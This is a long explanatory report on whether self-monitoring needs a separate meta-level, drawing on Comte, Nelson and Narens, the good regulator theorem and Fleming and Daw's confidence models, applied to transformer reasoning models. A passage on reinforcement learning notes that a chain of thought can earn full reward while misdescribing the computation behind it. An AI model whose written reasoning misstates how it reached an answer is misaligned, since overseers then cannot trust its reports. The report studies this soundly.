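# Whether self-monitoring requires a separate meta-level

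## The question, and how a transformer checks its own work

Self-monitoring is a system's ability to track its own work and change course when something goes wrong. Psychologists who study memory usually describe it with two levels: an object level that does the task, and a meta-level that monitors and controls the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down. Nelson and Narens (1990) gave this description its best-known form, taking the names of the levels from the mathematician David Hilbert. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, also seem to monitor themselves. They do so with a single neural network, and it is unclear whether one network can serve as both levels.

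Suppose that such a model has to multiply 17 by 24, and writes this:

> 17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4. 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 58. So the total is 398. Wait, that can't be right. 17 × 4 is 68, because 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 28. So the total is 340 + 68 = 408.

Text of this kind is called a chain of thought. This one is invented, but *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar real one. The model had to combine the numbers 20, 14 and 40 to reach 28. It wrote out five combinations, putting "not 28" after each of the first four and "this works" after 40 × 14 / 20. The question states the target, so the model only needs to compare two numbers to check a result. The multiplication above has no stated target, so if the model caught its slip, it did so some other way.

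Saying that "the model" did the checking is true but not useful, since the model also made the mistake. The same weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine what the network computes) produced the slip, the word "Wait" and the correction. The text doesn't show whether a check came before "Wait", because it would be identical either way. The network may have registered a discrepancy and produced "Wait" as a result, or training may have made "Wait" a likely word after a total, and only the recalculation that followed revealed the error.

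In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Researchers often use the word for any case in which a model reflects on its output and revises it, which Liu and colleagues think fits the psychological concept only loosely. The example counts as metacognition in this broad sense, but it might not in the psychologists' sense.

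### Comte's objection and the replies to it

The French philosopher Auguste Comte gave the classic statement of the general difficulty in 1830, in *Cours de philosophie positive*, where he attacked philosophers who hoped to discover the laws of thought by looking inward. He argued that observation needs an observer as well as a thing observed. He thought people could to some extent observe their own passions, because the organs of passion are anatomically distinct from those that observe. But they could not observe their own reasoning, because the same organ would have to do both. He wrote that "the thinker cannot divide himself into two", in the translation that James made familiar to English readers in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

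Comte also compared self-observation with sight. Some people had explained vision by saying that light paints pictures on the retina, and physiologists had replied that a second eye would then have to look at the pictures. Comte thought this objection applied more strongly to a mind that contemplates itself. He also objected to self-observation as a method, because even the simplest calculation leaves no attention for watching it, while someone who clears their mind in order to watch finds nothing going on there.

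John Stuart Mill's answer, which James also reprints, was that people can reflect on a mental act just after it ends, while the memory is still fresh. James accepted this and drew a stricter conclusion from it, that "no subjective state, whilst present, is its own object". Someone who says "I feel tired" is in the state of saying so, which differs from the tiredness of a moment before and even weakens it a little. This makes introspection as fallible as any other observation. Mill, however, held that we know our reasonings directly, and not merely by their results, which is how we might know what we had done while sleepwalking. The difference between direct knowledge and knowledge by results matters a good deal for transformers.

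Neuroscientists have tended to deny that there is only one organ. In *Introspection and Metacognition*, a 2011 lecture, Dehaene describes the mind as many partly specialised processors, some of which might observe others, and suggests that the prefrontal cortex is well placed to receive information from the rest. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, find it unsurprising that one set of brain regions should process information from another. This may well be right about brains, but it does not refute Comte's conditional, because it does not show that observation could occur if the observing and observed organs were identical. The reply therefore does not cover a system built from one network.

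Thomas Nelson took a different approach in his 1996 article "Consciousness and metacognition". According to Csíkos (2006), in *Tudatosság és metakogníció viszonya*, a Hungarian study of consciousness and metacognition, Nelson found psychologists' proposed solutions unsatisfactory and borrowed one from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski had worked on the liar paradox, the sentence "What I am now saying is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He resolved it by placing sentences about the world on an object level and sentences about the truth of those sentences on a meta-level, so that no sentence may refer to its own truth. Nelson proposed that thinking could have the same structure, with a meta-level that controls an object level and nothing that observes itself. Further levels could be added without end, each taking the one below as its object, though two are enough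 for most purposes.

Csíkos has a reservation, drawn from the philosopher Mark Sainsbury. Paradoxes like the liar can arise from a circle of sentences even if none refers to itself, as with "The next sentence is true" and "The previous sentence is false." The two-level picture of the mind also contains a circle, since monitoring runs upward and control runs downward. I think the objection damages the analogy more than the psychology. Contradiction is a defect of sentences, so two processes can influence each other in turn without it, as a thermostat and a heater do.

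Nelson's answer shows that self-observation is coherent once there are two levels, but it leaves open what the levels have to be made of. Grammarians describe English in English, and arithmetic can encode statements about its own proofs. Two levels can therefore share a single medium, and perhaps a single network.

### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that modify them. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it predicts one next token.

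Each layer has two kinds of component. Feed-forward units transform the hidden state at each position on its own. Attention heads move information between positions. For the current position $i$ and a position $j$ no later than it, a head computes a weight

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\mathbf{x}_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \mathbf{x}_j\right),$$

leaving aside a scaling constant. Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_j$ are the hidden states at the two positions, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices of weights belonging to that head, and the softmax function makes the results positive and makes them add up to one. The head then adds to position $i$ a mixture of information from the positions it has weighted, with the largest share from those with the largest $A_{ij}$. The model that Lee and colleagues studied has 576 such heads, and different heads pick out different things.

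Training fixes the weights, and they stay the same while the model answers. Only the input changes from one pass to the next. The software chooses a token from the predicted probabilities, often with some randomness, and appends it to the text, which becomes the input to the next pass. In the example, one pass produced "58" (or two passes did, if the model splits numbers into digits). Every later pass had "58" in its input, including those that produced the wrong total and the one that produced "Wait". "Wait" then became part of the input too, and made a recalculation more likely than a final answer.

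Information about the slip can reach later passes through the written token and through the hidden states at earlier positions, which attention heads use instead of the bare text. A head in a given layer can use only what the layers below it computed at those positions, so the last layer's output reaches later passes only through the token that the software chose. Much of the information in the hidden states is still available. If they had made "68" more likely but a random draw produced "58", traces of the better answer could remain available to a later check.

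Mill's contrast applies almost literally here. A check that used only the written tokens would rely on the results of the earlier work, and could find a mistake in someone else's sum just as well. A check that used the earlier hidden states would be closer to what Mill called direct knowledge. The architecture permits both, and only experiments can show which one a given model uses. Comte's worry about interference mostly does not apply, because the later passes that check a calculation leave the hidden states at earlier positions unchanged. This also limits control, since a check can change only what the model computes and writes next.

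### How reasoning models learn to check

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. To make a reasoning model, they then use reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Lee and colleagues applied the training method of DeepSeek R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, to a small base model, Qwen2.5-3B. They gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing the chain of thought between the prescribed markers.

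Neither reward is given for checking. Lee and colleagues' model still came to label every attempt as a failure or a success, presumably because a model that stops at the right combination receives more reward than one that stops at random. Rewarding correct answers can therefore favour checking, but it cannot guarantee that the model relies on the check it writes, since a chain of thought can receive full reward while misdescribing the computation behind it. Lee and colleagues cite a growing body of work suggesting that such mismatches occur, which is part of their reason for studying hidden states. They also found similar components in the base model before reinforcement learning began, so that training did not build the machinery from nothing.

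### Four meanings of "one undifferentiated system"

Comte's argument depends on the word "identical", and people who call a transformer one undifferentiated system rely on a similar word. They could mean that it has one set of weights, one circuit, one internal state or one role.

By construction, a transformer uses the same weights to reason and to check its reasoning, but this does little to settle whether self-monitoring requires a separate meta-level. The weights contain everything the network can do, and different inputs use different parts of them. Two copies of a network, one instructed to solve a problem and the other to grade the solution, share all their weights but do different jobs. Separate weights do not guarantee monitoring either. Two networks that solve a problem independently and then vote each have their own weights, but neither receives any information about how the other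 is working.

A circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour, is closer to what Comte meant by an organ. The question here is whether the components that produced "58" also produced "Wait". Researchers can test this by disabling components and seeing which behaviours disappear. Lee and colleagues stopped their model's checking by disabling as few as three attention heads. Such a result is evidence of a separate checking circuit only if the model can still do the task without those heads.

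One circuit that runs twice on different inputs produces two internal states, so the hidden state just before "58" and the one just before "Wait" will differ as vectors. The important question is whether the second carries information about the correctness of the answer that the first did not use. In a first-order model of confidence, one internal state produces both a decision and the confidence in it. In a second-order model, confidence comes from a state that is distinct from the one behind the decision but correlated with it. James's remark about saying "I feel tired" already describes two states in one mind, without claiming that there are two organs.

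Roles are relations between processes, and the same machinery can play different roles at different times. Csíkos (2022), in *Metacognitive and Non-Metacognitive Processes in Arithmetic Performance*, stresses that a level is "meta" only by its relative position, because each level has the one below it as its object and can itself be the object of the one above. He also suggests that the same process can move from the meta-level to the object level as people learn arithmetic. A system has only one role if every step it takes is just more work on the problem. The second calculation of 17 × 4 could be just another calculation with a different result. It counts as monitoring if it supplies information about the earlier step, and as control if that information then changes what the model does.

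The replies to Comte address different meanings of "separate meta-level". Dehaene's is about circuits, Mill's and James's are about states, and Nelson's is about roles, so a transformer could meet one author's criterion and fail another's.

This report begins with the requirements of the two-level framework, because no experiment can show that a system meets conditions nobody has stated. It then considers what kind of separation a system needs to detect its own errors, which theory can partly settle before anyone examines a network. The human evidence comes next, because it would be odd to require a machine to have a separation that people turn out to lack. Conventional programs then provide clear cases, since their designers know where the levels are. For transformers, the first step is to find the parts that check, and the second is to test whether those parts draw on the model's own processing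 and change it. Comparing one network in both roles with two separate networks shows what a second set of weights adds. A fair verdict on any particular system has to come after these steps.

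## What the monitoring-and-control framework requires

A second calculation of 17 × 4 counts as self-monitoring under a loose test if it informs and redirects the work. Nelson and Narens proposed a stricter test in *Metamemory*, their 1990 chapter on how people judge and control their own remembering. They built it from three principles that other authors had used separately.

### The three principles

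The framework has three principles. First, cognitive processes divide into two or more levels that are related in a particular way. Second, the meta-level contains a dynamic model of the object level, such as a mental simulation of it. Third, monitoring and control connect the levels and differ in the direction information flows.

Nelson and Narens compare these two flows to the two ends of a telephone handset. Control is like speaking into it. Information from the meta-level changes the object-level process or its state, which makes the process start, continue or stop. Speaking reveals nothing about the other end, so a system that controls something also needs to listen. Monitoring is like listening, and information from the object level updates the meta-level's model. Even a report of no change can matter if the model records when it arrived, since a learner who has made no progress for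 ten minutes is in a different position from one who has made none for ten seconds. They add that control and monitoring are independent logically, "even if not always psychologically", which leaves room for a single mechanism that does both.

The telephone comparison is inexact because each caller has some idea of the other. In the framework, the meta-level has a model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta-level. When someone searches memory for the capital of Finland, for example, the search contains no representation of the process that might stop it early.

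### Arrangements that do not qualify

Nelson and Narens also drew three arrangements that resemble theirs but lack part of it. In the first, instructions flow down but no information comes back, so a lawn sprinkler on a timer will run even in the rain. In the second, which they call "spylike", information flows up but nothing flows down. They compare it to a time traveller who may watch history but not affect it. The third is symmetrical, like two department chairmen who discuss their departments. Each learns about the other's department and may influence it, but neither is at a meta-level relative to the other.

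The spy example matters in practice for anyone studying a system from outside. A researcher may be able to read from a system's internal states whether its answer is correct, but the system may not use that information. The researcher still has to show that the information changes what the system does.

By Nelson and Narens's standard, one party monitors another from a higher level only if the relation between them is asymmetric. Two students who compare homework answers can find many mistakes, and each may correct their own work as a result. However useful this is, neither student monitors the other from a higher level, because the relation is the same in both directions.

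### A student who decides when to stop

The framework is easiest to follow in the case that Nelson and Narens chose, a college student preparing for an exam. The student begins by setting a goal, the "norm of study", which is the degree of mastery that an item needs now if the student is to recall it later. The norm depends on the kind of test and on how much the student expects to forget. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, translated the framework into algorithms for language models and wrote the norm as

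$$N_s = \rho^* \times (1 + \delta),$$

where $\rho^*$ is the performance the student wants and $\delta$ is an allowance for forgetting. A student who wants a mastery of 0.8 at the exam and allows 0.25 for forgetting would study each item until its mastery reached 1.0.

The student then studies an item and judges how well they know it. If they can currently recall the item, this is a judgment of learning, a prediction that they will recall it at the test. If they cannot, it is a feeling of knowing, a judgment about whether they know the item anyway or will remember it later. The student stops when they judge that their mastery has reached the norm. Otherwise they give the item more time, choose a strategy from a mental library that includes estimates of how fast each one works for each kind of item, and repeat the cycle. The learning is the object level, the judgment is monitoring, and the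 decision to stop or go on is control.

Following the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, Nelson and Narens place monitoring in short-term memory. People can monitor what is in long-term memory only by first copying it into short-term memory. The meta-level's library of strategies may itself be in long-term memory. So in their model the two levels share memory stores, and nothing in it requires the levels to occupy different parts of the brain.

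Sharing a store can cause mistakes. A student who has just read an item still has it in short-term memory and may take that as a sign of having learned it. Nelson and Narens expected people to judge their learning more accurately after a short delay, when they would have to retrieve the item from long-term memory, and their preliminary results supported this.

Students do stop studying too early. In an experiment that Nelson and Leonesio published in 1988, college students studied each item at their own pace, with instructions to continue until they were sure of recalling every item. They recalled 49% of the items on the test. This figure does not describe studying in general, because the experiment allowed only one study period per item and people often master material over repeated sessions. When Nelson and Leonesio asked for accuracy instead of speed, students spent up to ten seconds more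 per item, mostly on hard ones, but recalled very little more.

These students still meet the framework's conditions, as long as their judgments led them to stop. The framework does not require monitoring to be accurate, because a system can control its behavior using a distorted view of itself. Nelson and Narens treat introspection the way a specialist in optics treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions can be studied.

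The framework requires information to flow, and consistent reports do not guarantee that. In experiments that began in 1976, people studied pairs of numbers and words and then judged which answers they would be more likely to recognise. Their judgments were orderly (someone who ranked A above B and B above C usually ranked A above C) and hardly changed on a retest, but they barely predicted which answers people later recognised. Nelson and Narens compared this to a fun-house mirror, which shows the same distorted image every time.

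Nelson and Narens looked for the cause in 1979 with three groups of 27 or 28 people. Everyone took a recall test, judged how likely they were to recognise each answer they had missed, and then tried to pick it out from four alternatives. Nelson and Narens scored the judgments with a statistic called gamma, which is positive when people are more likely to recognise the answers they rated higher.

| Learning and delay | Correct recall | People with a positive gamma |
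|---|---|---|
| One study trial, immediate test | 35% | 63% (not significant) |
| Study until one correct recall, test after one week | 45% | 71% (marginal) |
| Study until one correct recall, test after three weeks | 25% | 86% (significant) |

The group that recalled least made the most accurate predictions, so overall recall did not determine their accuracy. The experiment could not separate the effects of better learning and a longer delay. Nelson and Narens eventually concluded that the items in their early studies had never registered in long-term memory well enough for anyone to monitor them.

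The same pattern of judgment and decision appears when people search their memories. A quick feeling of knowing comes before recall, and in the model the search continues while that feeling stays above a threshold and the person is willing to spend more time. People who gave up without an answer had searched longer when the feeling was stronger. This correlation fits the idea that the feeling controls the search but does not prove it, since something about the question could have produced both the feeling and the long search.

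### The refinements of 1994

Nelson and Narens returned to the framework in a 1994 chapter, "Why Investigate Metacognition?", where they clarified what a level is and added conditions on timing and control.

Levels are relational, as Csíkos also stresses. A student's feeling of knowing an answer is about a memory, but the feeling is itself on the object level when the student asks how far to trust it. The boundary between levels can also be fuzzy. This makes the framework harder to refute by inspection, because a system can have a meta-level without a component that is always the monitor or a sharp line around the monitoring.

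The two levels also run simultaneously. A student judges how the learning is going while still learning, and can therefore change course before the work is finished. But if every act of monitoring had to overlap with the process it concerns, the condition would exclude the confidence people express in an answer they have already given, which the 1990 chapter includes. A more workable reading is that the meta-level must be active while the larger task is still under way and can be changed. Anyone applying the framework to a machine that works one step at a time has to decide how strictly to take "simultaneously".

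To control the object level, the meta-level must change its mechanism, not just feed it input. In Nelson and Narens's example of a furnace, adding fuel only increases the input, whereas opening the damper changes how the furnace burns its fuel. The 1990 chapter set a looser condition, under which changing the state of the object-level process counted as control even if the process itself stayed the same.

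The line between input and mechanism is sometimes less clear than it is in a furnace. "Work more slowly" is an input to the person who hears it, but it also changes how they calculate. One way to decide such cases is to ask whether the object level would now treat the same material differently. It would if the person had started writing down every carried digit, but not if they had only been given another sum.

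### The requirements as a list

The core requirements below come from the 1990 chapter. The others restate what the 1994 chapter added.

1. Two levels (core). One process does the task, and another process has the first as its object.
2. Monitoring (core). Information about the object level reaches the meta-level and updates its state.
3. Control (core). Information from the meta-level changes what the object level does, by starting it, stopping it, keeping it going or altering it.
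4. A model (core). The meta-level contains a model of the object level. Monitoring keeps the model up to date, and control depends on it.
5. Asymmetry (core). The object level has no model of the meta-level.
6. Relational levels (1994). A process is "meta" only relative to another, and the boundary may be fuzzy. This relaxes the demand for two levels and adds no further test.
7. Simultaneity (1994). The meta-level operates while the object level is still at work.
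8. Control of the mechanism (1994). Control changes how the object level works and does not merely give it more input.

The sprinkler fails on monitoring, the spy on control and the chairmen on asymmetry. The framework does not require verbal reports. Psychologists rely on them to measure monitoring in people, but a system could monitor itself without being able to report it. The framework does not require separate machinery either, unless the requirement for a model implies it. A model and the thing it represents are usually distinct, so an argument for a separate part would have to start from that requirement.

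### The good regulator theorem

Nelson and Narens cite only one source to support the requirement for a model, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), which they say demonstrates that a system needs a model to move a dynamic process from its present state to a goal state. Conant and Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, and hoped their theorem would give brain science a theoretical basis.

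The theorem concerns a system, a regulator and the outcomes they produce together. At an airport, the system includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, while the regulator is the control tower. Let $S$ be the event in the system, which takes the value $s$ with probability $p(s)$, and let $R$ be the regulator's response, which follows the probabilities $p(r \mid s)$. A fixed function $\psi$ gives the outcome, $Z = \psi(R, S)$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

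$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z) \log_2 p(z),$$

as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. The theorem is that for the simplest optimal regulator there is a function $h$ from system events to responses such that $R = h(S)$. In other words, the event in the system completely determines the response.

For example, a student might study items of three difficulty levels, each equally common, and choose a short, medium or long session for each item. The item's difficulty is the disturbance, and the session length is the response.

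| Item | Short session | Medium session | Long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | mastered | time wasted | time wasted |
| Moderate | not mastered | mastered | time wasted |
| Hard | not mastered | not mastered | mastered |

Suppose the student gives moderate items a medium session and hard items a long one, but tosses a coin between short and medium for easy items. The outcome is then "mastered" with probability 5/6 and "time wasted" with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the student always gives easy items a short session, every item is mastered and the entropy falls to zero. The response is then a function of difficulty, because items of the same difficulty always get the same session length.

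The proof generalises this step. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response to an event $s$ and sometimes another, and that the two responses lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability to the response whose outcome is already more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes less even, which always lowers the entropy. (If the two outcomes are equally common, a shift in either direction lowers it.) This contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal, so all the responses that an optimal regulator makes to $s$ must lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random doesn't change the outcome, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves one response for each event.

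This result about probabilities is correct, but it gives little support to the demand for a model. The function $h$ can map different events to the same response, and can even be constant. Suppose wasted time did not matter, so "time wasted" in the table became "mastered". A student who gave every item a long session would then have an entropy of zero and would count as a model of the items, although the sessions would carry no information about which items were hard. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes this point about constant regulators and concludes that the theorem shows little about models.

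Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that simply copies its input would therefore count as a model of a very complex system. A theory of monitoring cannot start from that assumption, because it has to explain how the meta-level gets its information and why it is often wrong. The 49% result shows that people can be far from knowing the state of their own memory and far from optimal, whereas the theorem covers only optimal regulators.

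The theorem also falls short of Nelson and Narens's use of it in other ways. They need a claim about moving a process to a goal, but low entropy only means that the outcome is predictable. A thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would have low entropy in this sense. They also need a claim about change over time. Conant and Ashby allow the variables to depend on earlier events, so a regulator can have a memory, but their proof concerns a single choice of response, not a path from one state to another.

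Conant and Ashby acknowledged some of these limits. They noted that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is needlessly complex, and that "model" can be defined in so many ways that one could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definition. They also distinguished regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond to the resulting error. A cow's brain can respond to error by generating more heat once the blood has cooled, but sensors in the skin usually detect the cause, cold air, before that happens. A system that corrects its own slips responds to error, and for such systems Conant and Ashby claimed only the weaker sort of modelling, in which responses are a function of the system's events.

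None of this requires a separate part. Conant and Ashby distinguish the regulator as an object from the set of events that take place in it, and their theorem is about the events. The theorem assumes two sets of events and does not cover what produces them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2025 sequel to the explanation quoted above, extends the result to regulators with incomplete information. It describes all these theorems as behavioural because they relate a regulator's inputs to its outputs without specifying what is inside. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) is also cautious about applying the original theorem to neural networks, since it considers the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

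### Two repairs

Wentworth tried to find conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. He first gave the regulator evidence $X$ about the system instead of the system's state. The best response then depends on $X$ only through $P(S \mid X)$, the probability of each state given the evidence, and the simplest optimal regulator responds identically to any two pieces of evidence that give the same probabilities. This still shows only that the regulator behaves as if it had worked out the probabilities.

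The stronger result applies to a regulator with memory. The regulator receives the evidence $X$, stores a summary $M$ of it, and later receives a second piece of information that determines which decision it faces. Wentworth assumes that the regulator decides optimally and stores as little information as it can. The result also assumes that whenever two pieces of evidence imply different probabilities for the system's state $S$, the best choice differs in at least one of the possible later decisions. Under these conditions, $M$ must distinguish exactly those pieces of evidence that imply different probabilities, so it is equivalent to $P(S \mid X)$.

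An exam with penalties illustrates the reasoning. After studying, a student has a 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 chance of answering a question correctly, and makes a note for use in the exam. A correct answer gains one point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and a blank scores zero, so answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. If the student already knows that $c$ will be 1, the threshold is 0.5, and it is enough to write "answer" or "leave blank". If the student won't learn until the exam whether $c$ is 1 or 3, three different notes are needed, because a 0.6 chance is above the threshold of 0.5 when $c$ is 1 but below the threshold of 0.75 when $c$ is 3. Each of the three probabilities then has its own note, so the student has kept a model of their own knowledge.

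This gives some support to the requirement for a model, since people usually study before they know exactly what they will have to do with the material. But the support holds only if the system makes optimal decisions and needs to save storage, and a system that can easily access its earlier states, as a transformer can, may not need to. The resulting model is also simpler than the mental simulation that Nelson and Narens had in mind. It is a summary of what the current state probably is, and it could be a few bits in the same memory that holds the material.

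Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop the assumption of optimality and change what it means to have a model. They describe an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps. An observer chooses a set of good combinations of agent state $x$ and environment state $y$. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $K$ of good combinations that the two never leave once they are in it. The observer can then assign to each agent state the "belief" that the environment is in one of the states

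$$B(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in K \,\}.$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently, meaning that after each action and each sensor reading, the agent's new belief includes every environment state that is still possible. The belief may be less precise than the evidence allows, which they treat as forgetting.

Even a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25°C can be described as having beliefs about the temperature. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off, and the thermostat switches the heater off at 24 and on at 20. If the room starts between 20 and 24 degrees, the heater is on only from 20 to 23 and off only from 21 to 24. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is at 20 to 23 degrees whenever the heater is on. This attribution is consistent, but it adds nothing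 to a description of the switch.

The theorem covers even simpler cases. A doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with every clue and witness to reflect what the detective has learned. The theorem can therefore say that every good regulator has a model because it counts trivial models. Requiring a model for self-monitoring is informative only if trivial models are excluded. The state of the meta-level has to vary with the condition of the object level, and those variations have to affect control.

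Virgo and colleagues also consider systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. The model that their theorem attributes to the animal is still a model of its environment, not of the animal itself. An observer could obtain a model of the object level only by treating the meta-level as the agent and the object level as its environment. But the observer chooses where to draw the boundary around the agent, so the theorem cannot show that a system contains two levels.

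## What kind of separation detecting one's own error requires

The monitoring-and-control framework requires two levels but does not specify how separate they must be. Error detection allows a more exact answer, because we can work out what information a system needs to conclude that its own choice was wrong. Fleming and Daw (2017) did this in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* with three models of a person who makes a simple decision and then rates their confidence in it.

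Suppose someone watches dots drifting across a screen and has to say whether they are moving left or right. The true direction $d$ is $-1$ for left and $1$ for right, and both are equally likely beforehand. The person has a noisy internal state $X_{act}$, the decision state, which tends to be positive when the dots move right. They choose "right" ($a = 1$) if $X_{act}$ is above zero and "left" ($a = -1$) otherwise. Their confidence $z$ is the probability that the choice matches the true direction, given a confidence state $X_{conf}$. The three models differ in how they relate the confidence state to the decision state.

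### The first-order model

In the first-order model, one state does both jobs:

$$X_{act} \sim N(d, \sigma^2), \qquad X_{conf} = X_{act}.$$

The decision state is the true direction plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the dots are moving right:

$$P(d = 1 \mid X_{conf}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2X_{conf}/\sigma^2}}.$$

With noise of 1 and a state of $+0.2$, the person chooses "right", and their confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.60.

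Confidence in this model can never fall below 0.5. If the state is positive, the person chooses "right", and the formula gives more than one half. If it is negative, they choose "left", and their confidence is one minus the formula, which is again more than one half. Both cases reduce to

$$z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2}} \geq \frac{1}{2}.$$

Anyone who picks the more probable of two options and then uses the same information to calculate its probability must get at least one half, whatever the shape of the noise.

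A first-order system can therefore doubt its choice but cannot judge it to be wrong. Doubt can still be useful, because a confidence of 0.60 might prompt a second look, which might reveal the mistake. The word "Wait" in a chain of thought could come from this kind of doubt, in which case the recalculation after it would detect the error.

The bound assumes that the choice follows from the state and that both steps use the same knowledge. If a finger slips onto the wrong key, the decision state alone is enough to detect the mistake. The bound also fails for someone who knows that 80% of the displays move right but ignores this when choosing. At a state of $-0.2$ they would choose "left", but if they then took the 80% into account, their confidence in "left" would be only 0.27. An ideal observer would have used that knowledge when choosing, too.

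*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to language models. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the token that the network rated most probable, so those probabilities give no reason to reject it. This may not hold for a whole answer, because a sequence of most probable tokens is not necessarily the most probable sequence. Random sampling is more like the slipped finger, because the software may choose a token that the network rated below another.

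### The postdecisional model

The postdecisional model adds evidence that arrives after the choice:

$$X_{conf} = X_{act} + X_{new}, \qquad X_{new} \sim N(d, \sigma^2).$$

The sum has mean $2d$ and variance $2\sigma^2$. Both are twice as large as before, so the probability that the dots are moving right follows the same formula, with the new $X_{conf}$.

Suppose the person chose "right" on a state of $+0.2$, and the later evidence is $-1.2$. The confidence state is now $-1.0$, and confidence in "right" is $1/(1 + e^{2})$, or about 0.12. The person now thinks "left" is much more likely. Fleming and Daw define both error detection and a change of mind as cases where the chosen option seems less likely to be correct than an alternative.

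The later evidence can come from a new look at the screen or from further processing of what the person had already seen. For example, someone may answer quickly and realise a moment later what was on the screen.

In this model, a person can detect their own errors without representing the decision process. They only need an up-to-date opinion about the dots and a record of which answer they gave. Error detection alone therefore does not show that a system has a model of its object level, which Nelson and Narens require.

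### The second-order model

In the second-order model, the decision state and the confidence state are separate but correlated:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X_{act} \\ X_{conf} \end{pmatrix} \sim N\left( \begin{pmatrix} d \\ d \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_{act}^2 & \rho\,\sigma_{act}\sigma_{conf} \\ \rho\,\sigma_{act}\sigma_{conf} & \sigma_{conf}^2 \end{pmatrix} \right).$$

Each state has its own noise, and the correlation $\rho$ measures how closely the errors in the two states are related. Fleming and Daw introduce the model with two people. An actor watches the dots and answers, while a rater watches the same dots and judges whether the actor was right. The rater can see the dots and hear the answer but cannot observe the actor's internal state. Fleming and Daw propose that people judge their own decisions by the same calculation the rater uses.

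The rater combines the confidence state with the choice:

$$P(d \mid X_{conf}, a) \propto P(d \mid X_{conf}) \; P(a \mid X_{conf}, d).$$

The last term is the probability that the actor would have made this choice if the true direction were $d$. To find it, the rater estimates the decision state. Given $X_{conf}$ and $d$, the decision state is Gaussian with mean and standard deviation

$$m_d = d + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{act}}{\sigma_{conf}}\,(X_{conf} - d), \qquad s = \sigma_{act}\sqrt{1 - \rho^2},$$

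so the probability of choosing "right" is $\Phi(m_d / s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose both states have noise of 1, the correlation is 0.6, the choice was "right" and the confidence state is $-1$. Then $s$ is 0.8, and the calculation is as follows.

| | If the dots move right | If the dots move left |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this direction, given the confidence state alone | 0.119 | 0.881 |
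| Expected decision state, $m_d$ | $-0.2$ | $-1.0$ |
| Probability of choosing "right", $\Phi(m_d/s)$ | 0.401 | 0.106 |
| Product of the two probabilities | 0.048 | 0.093 |

Confidence in "right" is $0.048/(0.048 + 0.093)$, or about 0.34. The rater concludes that the choice was probably wrong.

From the confidence state alone, the rater would have put the probability of "right" at 0.12. It rises to 0.34 because the actor's choice is also evidence, reflecting some information that the rater lacks. In this example, an actor is almost four times as likely to say "right" when the dots are moving right as when they are moving left. Even with a confidence state of zero, which favours neither direction, the rater's confidence in the choice would be 0.69, because the actor is usually correct.

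The choice reveals only the sign of the decision state, not its size. If the rater also had access to the state's value, which was only $+0.2$, confidence would drop from 0.34 to 0.27. Partial access to one's own decision process can therefore produce higher confidence than full access would.

Fleming and Daw predicted from this that people should judge their accuracy better after choosing than before. They later found that Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń had run a suitable experiment, in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied earlier. Confidence ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers better when people gave them after deciding than when they gave them after seeing the word but before deciding. Confidence was also lower after the decision, as the model predicts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

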